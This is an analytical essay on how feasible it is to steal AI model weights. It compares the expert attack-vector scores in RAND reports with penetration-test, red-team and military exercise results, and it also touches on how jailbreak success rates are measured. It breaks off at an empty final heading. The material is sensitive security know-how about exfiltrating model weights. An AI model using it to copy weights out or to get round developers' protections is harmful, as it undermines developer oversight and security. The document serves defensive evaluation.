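# What red-team and penetration-test results say about how feasible it is to steal AI model weights

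## What feasibility ratings claim and which tests could check them

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. They are expensive to produce, but anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US non-profit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a trained model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Nevo and colleagues asked experts how likely attackers of different strength are to succeed with each method of stealing weights.

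The experts' ratings are judgements, but they can be compared with the results of authorised attacks. Governments and companies have long paid or ordered people to attack their own networks and buildings, and some of the results are public. Few of these attacks targeted model weights, but most of the methods RAND lists are general, so the results may still support or undercut the ratings.

### The methods, the attackers and the levels of protection

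Nevo and colleagues list 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that help an attacker reach or copy the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, abusing credentials such as passwords, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten backup. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as inferring a model's weights from its answers. The remaining four are eavesdropping and other unusual routes to data, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. The researchers included a vector if they found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that are not public. It is therefore mostly settled that each method can work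 somewhere, and the ratings concern how often it would work and for which attackers.

The attackers fall into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
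| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has access to sensitive resources instead |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in cyber, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
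| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades |

The figures are rough ceilings, and each class includes the capacities of those below it. A modestly resourced team, meaning a handful of skilled people with weeks or months and no access to a state's hacking tools, falls roughly at OC2 to OC3. Many authorised testers fit this description. Nevo and colleagues put a criminal syndicate in OC3 together with a disgruntled senior researcher who may know little about hacking, because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

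Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker classes. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, and an SL3 system can likely thwart syndicates and insiders. The claim is weaker for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. Each level has a benchmark list of protective measures. The SL1 list is close to what a company gets from modern cloud platforms and standard commercial products: multifactor authentication, single sign-on, reasonably frequent software updates, off-the-shelf network security and internal reviews.

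### How the experts' views became scores

The researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government national security staff who specialise in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts gave estimates before seeing the tentative scores, then suggested changes and debated the scores in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, since the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

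Nevo and colleagues describe the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, rounded to a whole number. The scores are not arithmetic means because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. Nevo and colleagues also discarded any opinion that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not use a method that several of its members had already used.

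Each whole number stands for a band of probability. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. What the probability refers to takes more care to state:

- The attempt is a single operation by one attacker. The score describes whichever actor in the class is most capable of using that vector.
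- The target is an average technology company with SL1 protection. If the vector consists in defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the target has that defence too.
- Success means that the step directly advances the theft, even if the attacker needs further steps to obtain the weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions does not count.
- The probability covers three things together: the weakness exists in the target, the attacker can exploit it (including any earlier steps it depends on), and the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and risk.

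A score is therefore not the probability that somebody ends up with the weights. It is also not interchangeable with a breach rate, the share of all tests in which the testers reached their stated goal, because testers do not choose their targets or goals to fit RAND's definition. In particular, the scores do not describe attacks on hardened targets, whose owners have invested in protection beyond ordinary commercial practice. Military networks and nuclear sites are often hardened targets.

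Half of the 38 vectors, with their scores, give an idea of the range:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Password guessing and cracking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
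| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Code flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Incorrect configuration or security policy implementation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped (isolated) networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
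| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating physical protections built into hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Break-in by armed attackers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Compromising outside code that the target builds in | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
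| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Amateurs score 1 on 28 of the 38 vectors. The large jump is between OC2 and OC3. A lone professional scores 4 on two vectors and never reaches 5, while OC3 attackers score 4 or 5 on thirteen. Nine vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for states (the report's text gives the count as eight, but its table shows nine). Misconfiguration scores no higher than 3 even for the strongest states, presumably because even a large budget can't let an attacker exploit a mistake the target hasn't made.

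The OC3 column is also ambiguous. Each score describes the most capable actor in the class, so a 5 for expanding illegitimate access might refer to a hacking crew or to an employee who already has an account, and the table does not separate the two. A test that begins outside the organisation is directly comparable only to a score for the hacking crew.

### What depends on a score, and how firmly the experts held it

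The benchmark first includes defences against an attack vector at the lowest security level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so protection against it starts at SL3, while protection against planted job candidates starts at SL4. The researchers also revised the benchmarks in repeated consultation with experts, so they did not apply the rule mechanically. Still, the difference between a 1 and a 2 matters more than any other on the scale. If teams with modest resources regularly succeeded against ordinary companies with a vector that the experts rate 1 for OC3, some defences would belong at a lower level than RAND put them.

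Even a score of 1 can leave a high overall risk of theft because, as Nevo and colleagues warn, many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. At the top of that score's band, where each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 89 percent of the time.

The experts differed relatively little on the four categories of conventional computer intrusion, but their views varied widely on physical intrusion, suppliers, human intelligence and unusual access to data. They were particularly divided over side-channel attacks, which read secrets from leaked signals such as electromagnetic emissions, and over direct access to zero-days at scale. They mostly agreed that nobody could be confident about attacks specific to AI. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the state attackers of OC4 and OC5. Testers with modest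 resources resemble the attackers in OC1 to OC3, so those ratings are easier to check, but test results are least able to settle the disagreement about states.

Nevo and colleagues give reasons to think the ratings may be too low. Many of the national security experts told them that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based only on detected attacks would be too low. The ratings also describe feasibility in 2024, and the researchers marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: all five AI-specific ones, social engineering and password cracking.

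### The 2026 report on algorithmic insights

In July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers the theft of techniques and know-how that can leak in conversation as well as in files. The report keeps the same five attacker classes and presents its framework as an extension of the one for weights, so the 2024 ratings still stand. It lists 44 vectors and describes 38 as inherited and six as new. The new list matches the old one less closely than that suggests, because it omits password cracking and some other earlier vectors.

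Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected new ratings from 20 experts at a workshop in May 2025, half of whom took part remotely. The experts gave a yes-or-no judgment on each vector, and the researchers pooled the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. The resulting score seems closer to the share of experts who think an attack is feasible than to the probability that it succeeds. The comparison is limited in any case, because the appendix cited for the full scores covers the compartmentalization of sensitive information and contains no scores.

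Their summary of the findings suggests that ratings may have shifted. The experts considered several vectors feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials, misconfiguration, social engineering and software supply chain compromise. In 2024, supply chain compromise scored only 1 for amateurs. The change may reflect new opinion, the different asset or the different scale, but we can't tell which without the scores. The 2024 table is still the one to test for weight theft.

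### Kinds of authorised attack

Every authorised attack has rules of engagement, the agreed limits on what the testers may do, to whom and for how long. But the tests differ a good deal in what they can show about a feasibility rating.

A penetration test is an attempt to find and exploit weaknesses within an agreed scope, such as a company's internet-facing servers. The testers usually want to find as many weaknesses as time allows, so they may make little effort to hide, and the client may give them an ordinary employee's account to save time. The results provide evidence about unpatched software, misconfiguration, weak passwords and how an intruder could expand their access. A test that starts from a supplied account doesn't cover initial access, the attacker's first foothold inside the target's systems. RAND's benchmarks introduce mandatory external reviews at SL2 and ongoing penetration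 testing at SL3.

A red team pursues an attacker's goal, such as copying a particular database, while testing whether the defenders notice and respond. Most staff do not know about the operation, but a few employees, called trusted agents, liaise with the testers and can step in if something goes wrong. A successful red team demonstrates one complete chain of vectors, which is closer to a real theft than a list of flaws, but it reveals little about the vectors the team did not need to try. The SL3 benchmark of Nevo and colleagues requires an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the target's design and code, which is more help than most outside attackers would have.

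Adversary emulation is a red-team operation that copies the known methods of a particular kind of attacker, such as a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service. It shows whether a target would withstand methods that investigators have already documented. But a team that copies a state's methods does not have its resources. Five people following the published methods of an OC4 group can only do five people's work, and they lack any tools the group has kept secret.

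In an undercover test, investigators conceal who they are and try to get themselves, or a forbidden object, past guards, checkpoints or purchasing controls. The staff believe the encounter is real, so the result reflects how they normally behave. Such tests are relevant to two of RAND's attack vectors, direct physical access and the evasion of physical access controls. The experts gave every attacker below the level of a state a feasibility rating of 1 on the second vector. Getting inside a building does not complete either vector in RAND's sense unless it brings the intruder nearer to the weights.

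In a mock armed attack, role-players with simulated weapons attack a guarded site, and referees decide who would have been hit and whether the attackers reached their objective. For safety, the guards must know an exercise is under way, which removes much of the surprise. The relevant rating, for armed break-in, is 1 for attackers up to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. That rating includes the attacker's willingness to go ahead, which an exercise cannot measure because the role-players don't risk prison or death.

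In an expert system review, specialists receive the product itself, often with its source code and documentation, and try to defeat its protections in a laboratory. These reviews provide the most direct evidence on how feasible it is to exploit code flaws in access control systems and to penetrate hardware security, both of which the experts rated hard for anyone below OC4. When reviewers succeed, they establish that a flaw exists and that skilled people can exploit it. They do not have to reach the machine unobserved or get past anyone watching it, so their success does not show how often an outsider would get the chance.

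## What a breach rate can and cannot say about a rating

Even if a team of testers breaks into nine of its ten clients, that result can't by itself show that RAND's experts rated the usual methods of intrusion too low, because each rating is for a single method and a breach rate is for whole tests. Using a breach rate to check a rating assumes that the targets, the testers, the goals and the counting of attempts all match. They rarely do, although it is often possible to tell which way a mismatch biases the comparison.

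### Four mismatches

The experts imagined a target with SL1 protection, the level of an average company. If testers defeat a better-protected target, the average company should be at least as easy to defeat, so the result supports a high rating. If they fail, the average company may still be easy to defeat. For a target below SL1, such as a network full of software that the vendor no longer updates, only failures are informative, because the average company should be at least as hard to defeat. An organisation can be above SL1 in some ways and below it in others, such as having strict guards at the gate but weak passwords inside, so each attack method has to be compared separately.

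The testers' skills and resources also differ from those of the attacker class. A score describes the most capable actor in its class, so an average team can fail even when the score is high. *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (Holm and Sommestad, 2017) reports that eight of 1,223 attacks succeeded using ready-made exploit code chosen from the results of automated vulnerability scans. Holm and Sommestad concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who couldn't adapt their tools, but this doesn't show how professionals who can adapt them would do. Headcount and budget are also a poorer guide to ability than they were when RAND defined the classes. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available,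 even to people without special expertise.

The testers' goal may be easier or harder to meet than RAND's standard for success, which is a step that directly advances the theft. A test that ends when an employee opens a malicious attachment can count as a breach without meeting that standard. A red team that never reaches its target database may still have cracked passwords and expanded its access. RAND would count each of those steps as a success if it led towards the weights, but a report that gives only the final outcome omits them. Even a complete breach may not include the last part of a weight theft, which is copying out the weights. Many tests stop once the team controls the organisation's accounts or has copied a few sensitive files. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and Nevo and colleagues expect that size to make copying easier to notice or prevent.

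A breach rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined this problem in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI model to ignore its safety rules. One earlier study reported 89 percent success for its own method and 31 percent for an older one, but it allowed its own method 392 responses per request and the older one only one. A method that works 1 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent one model undisguised requests 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, they got at least one successful answer for 83 percent of the requests.

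Phishing tests have the same ambiguity. If one employee in 400 gives away a password, the success rate per message is 0.25 percent, but the operation has succeeded, and RAND's scores refer to the operation.

### Alternative routes and successive steps

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a real campaign will typically combine several attack vectors, in sequence or in parallel. A breach rate reflects the whole combination.

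If a team can try five independent routes, each of which works 20 percent of the time, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so at least one works 67 percent of the time. A breach rate of two in three is therefore consistent with a score of 1 on RAND's scale for every route the team tried. The overall rate is also weak evidence about any single route. If one of the five really worked 70 percent of the time, which would be a 4 on RAND's scale, the overall rate would rise only to 88 percent, and it would take about two dozen comparable tests to distinguish the two rates reliably. A report that names the route that worked is much more useful than one that gives only the breach rate.

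Successive steps have the opposite effect, because every step must succeed. If three independent steps each work 80 percent of the time, the chance that all three work is 0.8³, or 51 percent. A red team that fails in half its operations may therefore be using methods that are all on the border between ratings of 4 and 5. Real operations mix the two patterns, because attackers who fail with one technique can switch to another. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes this about the step of running malicious code. An attacker who can try two independent techniques, each with a 55 percent chance of working, has an almost 80 percent chance of completing a step.

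Independence is doubtful when the same people run all the defences. A company that neglects its software updates probably neglects its passwords too. If the five routes always succeed or fail together, the chance of a breach is 20 percent instead of 67. If no two of them ever work against the same target, it is 100 percent. The three-step chain's chance of success can be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent.

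The chain calculation doesn't work on RAND's own scores, because each score already covers any earlier steps that its vector depends on. Multiplying the scores of successive vectors would count those steps twice.

### What a few tests can rule out

If ten tests out of ten succeed, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the true success rate is 74 percent, because at that rate ten straight successes would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Likewise, if all ten fail, the upper bound is 26 percent. If none of n tests succeeds and n is above 30, the upper bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

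The exact calculation can be compared with the five probability bands of RAND's scale:

| Tests | If all succeed, true rate is above | Scores ruled out | If none succeeds, true rate is below | Scores ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | None | 95% | None |
| 2 | 22% | 1 | 78% | 5 |
| 5 | 55% | 1 and 2 | 45% | 4 and 5 |
| 10 | 74% | 1 to 3 | 26% | 3 to 5 |
| 14 | 81% | 1 to 4 | 19% | 2 to 5 |

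One successful breach is not enough to contradict even a score of 1, but two in two tests are, provided that the tests match the score's definition and that their success was not the reason they were published. If no attempt succeeds, it takes 14 attempts to confirm a score of 1.

With so few tests, even the choice of formula matters. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), an evaluation of AI agents in hacking contests, gives a 95 percent interval of 21 to 100 percent for a technique that worked in its only trial, and 21 to 94 percent for one that worked in two of three trials. Both intervals match the Wilson interval, a common approximation. For the single success, the exact one-sided lower bound is 5 percent, so only the approximation would rule out a score of 1.

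A bound is also a worst case and should not serve as the best estimate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose estimating the probability of an event as 2/(5n) when it has not happened in n trials. For ten failed tests this gives 4 percent, far below the upper bound of 26 percent. They add that combining bounds compounds the pessimism. If testers succeed in all ten trials of each of three successive steps, multiplying the three lower bounds gives 41 percent for the chain, which is more cautious than 95 percent confidence requires.

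The calculation assumes independent trials with a constant chance of success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last response, has run one trial. Repeated successes are not always independent either. All eight successes in Holm and Sommestad's experiment used the same exploit module, so they are closer to one finding about one flaw than to eight findings.

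### How testers differ from real attackers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a definition quoted by IBM, describes penetration testers as using "all available documentation" and "working under specific constraints". The documentation gives them an advantage over most outside attackers, but the constraints put them at a disadvantage.

Time is often the tightest constraint on a test, whereas an OC3 operation has several months. In 1996, Erland Jonsson and a colleague at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden presented an experiment in which students tried to break into a computer system. According to the *Conference Report*, the times to a breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. On that distribution, the same attackers would breach the same system in 22 percent of one-hour tests and 95 percent of twelve-hour tests, which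 would correspond to scores of 2 and 5.

Testers can't bribe or threaten staff or use real violence, so ordinary tests leave out most of RAND's human intelligence category. They also have to avoid disrupting the client's business, so they are reluctant to use an exploit that might crash a server. Most lack a stockpile of unknown software flaws. Nevo and colleagues give $500,000 as an illustrative cost for a single flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser, which is half the budget of an OC3 operation. A state that already has a stockpile pays much less for each additional attack.

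RAND's score accounts for whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, but a test doesn't, because testers don't risk arrest. Suppose testers succeed in 70 percent of their attempts at a dangerous method, but a real attacker with the same skills would go ahead only half the time. The figure comparable to RAND's is then 35 percent, which lowers the score from 4 to 2. This correction is probably largest for physical intrusion, where the attacker has to be present, and small for attacks from a country that won't extradite.

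Testers may also get help from inside, such as a supplied account or a trusted agent who lets them continue after defenders have caught them. Testers with a supplied account might reach their goal 90 percent of the time. If outsiders would obtain such an account in only 30 percent of operations, their success rate by that route is 27 percent. The 90 percent figure is a better estimate for a disloyal employee, who already has an account.

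### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

When a modestly resourced team succeeds, it shows that the attack is possible against that target with those means. This evidence is stronger if the team worked under handicaps and weaker if it had inside help. A failure is harder to interpret. The target may have resisted, but the test may also have been too short, the team may have lacked a particular skill, or the attack may never have reached the target. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, warns that a timeout or delivery failure does not by itself show resistance. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's calls a set of standard security tests a "badness-ometer", with readings from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team's failure to find risks in an AI model does not mean the risks are low, particularly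 if the team had limited access or resources.

This asymmetry helps less in checking a rating than in judging whether a particular target is secure, because most of RAND's attack vectors are already known to work somewhere. Schneier (2007) argued in *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?* that a penetration test with enough time and money will find vulnerabilities. One more success therefore gives little reason to change a rating, unless the team had fewer resources than the experts thought necessary.

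Kaur expresses this idea as the ratio of the result's probability if the target is weak to its probability if the target is strong. If testers breach 90 percent of both weak and strong targets, neither a success nor a failure is evidence of which kind they faced. If they breach 90 percent of weak targets but only 10 percent of strong ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the target is strong by nine. A failure can be good evidence, but only if someone has measured how often the same team succeeds against a target with known weaknesses. Kaur writes about AI models and finds that laboratories almost never report such a measurement even for those.

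### Whether to treat test results as probabilities

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they validly measure comparable quantities, which requires a defined population of attacks and a defined criterion of success. They note that red teaming is often used instead to show that an attack can succeed. Authorised attacks on organisations seldom meet the conditions for comparison, because the clients are rarely a random sample, each client sets its own scope, and the teams differ. Security scores can also give false precision. *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (2020) criticises one testing manual for producing a score that does not depend on the attacker's goals or capabilities.

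But the experts' ratings are also rough estimates, in bands 20 percentage points wide, so a moderately biased test might still put a vector in the right band or the one next to it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", so analysts should combine prior knowledge with sparse data instead of relying on a cautious upper bound.

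The ratings can supply that prior knowledge. Suppose a score of 1 means the odds are four to one that a vector works 10 percent of the time rather than 50 percent. One success in a well-matched test would change the odds to five to four in favour of 50 percent, while one failure would change them to about seven to one in favour of 10 percent. Such updating is reasonable for trials that count attempts with a single method against ordinary targets. An overall breach rate can't be used to update a particular rating this way unless the testers also recorded which methods they tried and which worked.

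## Military exercises from Eligible Receiver 97 to the present

The US military has attacked its own computers since the early 1990s to test their defenses. The earliest tests give the clearest counts of successes and failures. Later tests resemble a real theft much more closely, but the Pentagon classifies the results and publishes mostly summaries without numbers. Many of the later targets were better defended than an average company, so successful attacks on them are better evidence about RAND's ratings than failed ones.

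### Counted attacks in the early 1990s

In 1996 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined how well the Pentagon protected its computers. It drew partly on attacks that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) had made on military systems to find their weaknesses. GAO's *Information Security* (1996), Jack Brock's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, puts DISA's success rate at 65 percent. A news report on the study, the Minnesota Daily's *Computer attacks on Pentagon growing, report says* (1996), says that DISA made 38,000 attacks over the Internet, and that the target organisations detected only 4 percent of the successful ones and reported 27 percent of those detected to DISA. Together, these figures imply that the targets detected roughly 990 of about 24,700 successful attacks and reported roughly 270, or about one in 90 of the successful attacks.

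DISA counted enough attacks that chance hardly affects the 65 percent figure. A bigger problem is that DISA counted attacks on systems, whereas RAND scores operations, each of which can try many systems. If attacks succeed independently at that rate, an intruder who tries three systems will get into at least one about 96 percent of the time. Neither account describes DISA's techniques, so the rate can't be assigned to any one attack vector.

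The targets were also weak by later standards. Brock testified that Pentagon policies did not require periodic vulnerability assessments or the correction of known flaws, and that many administrators lacked the training and time to do their jobs properly. According to a notice of the hearing from IEEE (1996), an engineering society, the systems held sensitive but unclassified information, and earlier reports had put the success rate somewhat higher. A company with today's standard commercial protection is probably a harder target than these systems, so the 65 percent success rate is little help in checking a 2024 rating. The detection figures are more interesting, because someone copying terabytes of weights needs to stay unnoticed for a while, and DISA's targets failed to notice 96 percent of the successful attacks.

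In a real intrusion in March and April 1994, two hackers attacked the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, a research centre for command and control, more than 150 times. According to Brock, they used fairly common techniques, including Trojan horses (harmful programs disguised as useful ones) and sniffers, which collect passwords as they pass through a network. These were enough to take control of the lab's network and steal research data about the orders that tell pilots what to attack. The hackers also used the lab's computers to attack a NASA centre, an Air Force base and defence contractors. The lab discovered them only when a systems administrator noticed a file that should not have been there. One hacker was a 16-year-old in Britain, and the police had not yet caught the other when Brock testified.

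The methods look like those of an OC1 or OC2 operation, although GAO thought it quite possible that at least one of the two attackers worked for a foreign country. The theft of research files is also closer to the theft of model weights than anything in DISA's statistics. But the Senate subcommittee asked GAO to examine this case because it was serious, so the case can't show how often such attackers succeed.

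### Eligible Receiver 97

Eligible Receiver 97, which the Joint Staff held in June 1997, is the best known of the military exercises. Some of the most repeated claims about it come from its script rather than from actual break-ins. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. Officials from several agencies had to recommend a response, and one stated objective was to practise crisis planning without notice.

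*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes the documents the Pentagon declassified, including a redacted video made after the exercise. In the video, Keith Abernethy, the red team's chief targeting officer, says the team used off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. He says the team had the defenders "on the run by the third day" and used only about 30 percent of what it could have. According to Martelle, the team got into Pentagon networks and seriously degraded the systems commanders use to direct their forces.

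Abernethy is not a neutral witness. He and Michael Sare, who led the red team, have campaigned for years to get the documents released, because they see the exercise as a warning. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of briefing slides from the same month, gives their account some independent support. The slides note that the restoration of systems "continues" and that the NSA had given DISA 80 percent of its list of vulnerabilities. They also schedule technical briefings or assistance visits for six organisations:

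- Special Operations Command and Pacific Command
- the Defense Logistics Agency
- the National Military Command Center
- Space Command
- Transportation Command

At least some of the intrusions into military networks must have been real, because technicians would have had little to restore after a purely imaginary attack. The technicians' visits don't prove that the team entered all six organisations, however, and the censors blanked out the four pages that follow the heading "What happened?". Neither Martelle nor the slides mention a command that kept the team out, but with so much of the material missing, that is only weak evidence that none did.

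The attacks on civilian infrastructure appear to have been fictional. Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, in a passage that Martelle quotes, describes a scenario in which hackers attack the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities. A tasking order from the exercise also mentions more than a dozen attacks on civilian power systems, and raids on two satellite tracking sites in which attackers take four hostages. Martelle calls these events fictional in his list of the documents, but in his introduction he credits the red team with demonstrating that it could compromise civilian infrastructure networks. His descriptions of the documents give no indication that anyone actually entered a power company's network, so the exercise is evidence about military networks in 1997 and not about the grid.

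Kaplan's account also covers only two of the three phases. The newly released papers describe the third, in which cyberattacks accompanied physical attacks, such as the hijacking of a ship. It is unclear how much of this phase actually took place. Martelle writes in one passage that role-players carried out a real hijacking at sea, but he describes the slides about it as "relating entirely fictional events".

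The red team is hard to place in one of RAND's classes because Martelle gives neither its size nor its preparation time. The NSA as an institution would belong in OC4 or OC5. A team limited to public tools loses much of what separates those classes from OC3, but its members keep their skills and whatever they know about military networks. The exercise probably shows what an unusually good OC3 team could have done in 1997, and an ordinary criminal group might not have managed it.

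In 1998, teenagers without the NSA's background broke into military computers in an incident known as Solar Sunrise. Martelle treats both this incident and the earlier exercise as signs that the Pentagon's system for responding to intrusions could not cope with a fast-moving crisis. A Marine general who observed the exercise had already reported that it was difficult to tell criminal activity from a directed attack, which made it unclear whether the military or the police should respond. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint force for defending its networks, a forerunner of today's Cyber Command.

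The easiest reason to doubt an exercise is that its organizers may have arranged for the attackers to succeed. Nobody did that for the teenagers in Solar Sunrise, so the incident supports the exercise on this point. As with Rome Laboratory, though, there is no count of the people who tried the same thing and failed.

### Yearly assessments since 2003

Eligible Receiver was a single event, but since fiscal 2003, which began in October 2002, Congress has required the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to carry out regular assessments. The office pays for red teams to attack the networks of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. Most attacks take place during large training exercises. Separate assessment teams record what the attackers did, how the defenders reacted and whether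 the command could still carry out its mission.

An exercise lasts only a week or two, so DOT&E also sponsors "persistent" operations, in which a red team spends much longer on a network. These teams quietly look for access, increase their privileges and move from one system to another, then give their access to the red team that plays the enemy in the exercise. This makes the exercise more realistic, since a foreign intelligence service would also prepare in advance. As a result, some exercise teams begin inside the network, and their results are evidence about the later steps of an intrusion, not about initial access.

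DOT&E based its fiscal 2018 summary on more than 50 assessments of commands and military services and nearly 70 tests of equipment. That summary was the first considered here to report that, in a growing number of cases, red teams had more difficulty getting into networks or keeping their access. DOT&E attributed this partly to better defences and partly to a lack of time to prepare the attacks. It estimated that defences were not improving faster than the capabilities of potential adversaries, and it again found that simple attack techniques too often put missions at risk.

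According to that summary, an Army red team took part in more than 200 events during the year and met or exceeded its objectives in most of them. Those objectives were for "threat portrayal", meaning how well the team imitated a particular enemy, so the figure doesn't show that the team broke into most of its targets.

DOT&E also analysed four years of exercises, from fiscal 2014 to 2017, and found that red teams preferred stolen credentials to software vulnerabilities. Other hacking tools carry a greater risk of detection. This preference doesn't show how often the teams succeeded, but teams that were free to choose probably would not have kept relying on stolen credentials if they could seldom get them. The finding fits the experts' score of 4 for an OC3 attacker who uses exposed credentials, and the networks in the exercises were in many respects better protected than the company the experts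 had in mind.

The red teams were weaker than the attackers they played. DOT&E wrote in fiscal 2018 that a gap remained between the teams and the most advanced state attackers, and that the best teams were overscheduled and losing their most skilled members to commercial jobs. A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* called the gap "widening". For fiscal 2022, DOT&E still described the ability to portray state attackers as limited, because of persistent shortages of people and resources. The assessments therefore can't show what OC5 attackers could do. They are more useful for OC3, because that class is roughly a small professional team without a state's best tools.

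In the same fiscal 2022 summary, DOT&E wrote that years of assessments had confirmed the assumption that attackers have already breached the Pentagon's networks. That assumption is the basis of "Zero Trust", a design in which systems keep checking users and devices already inside the network.

The most informative summary for RAND's ratings covers fiscal 2023, when red teams attacked nine commands and four military services. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that perimeter defences were effective at most of them. Several commands had become better at detecting and responding to threats, so defenders stopped more red teams short of their objectives. Defences inside the perimeter were often lacking, and red teams that were inside "were generally successful".

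The red teams' success inside the networks supports one of the highest ratings in RAND's table. The experts gave OC3 attackers a 5, meaning a more than 80 percent chance of success, for expanding illegitimate access. Red teams of comparable strength generally managed this on military networks, whose internal defences are unlikely to be worse than an average company's. "Generally" could describe a success rate of 70 percent or 95 percent, so the finding fits a 4 as well as a 5, but it would be hard to reconcile with a 1 or a 2.

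The effective perimeters do not show that the ratings for initial access are too high, because the targets were hardened and the exercises were short compared with the several months that an OC3 attacker has. DOT&E considered a persistent adversary "highly likely to penetrate any defensive perimeter, given enough time". Some units were also easier to attack than the headquarters above them. DOT&E saw the most room for improvement in the services' component commands, which long-running red teams could target, and it found that local defenders with better resources and training tended to be more capable.

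These tests rarely covered commercial clouds. The Pentagon was moving classified data to them but could not independently assess their security because it had limited access to the providers' proprietary infrastructure. DOT&E completed two assessments of one provider's Zero Trust environment that year, which were much narrower than an attack on the whole platform. The military results therefore leave out an important part of the system for an AI developer that keeps its weights in a commercial cloud.

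### The position in the latest report

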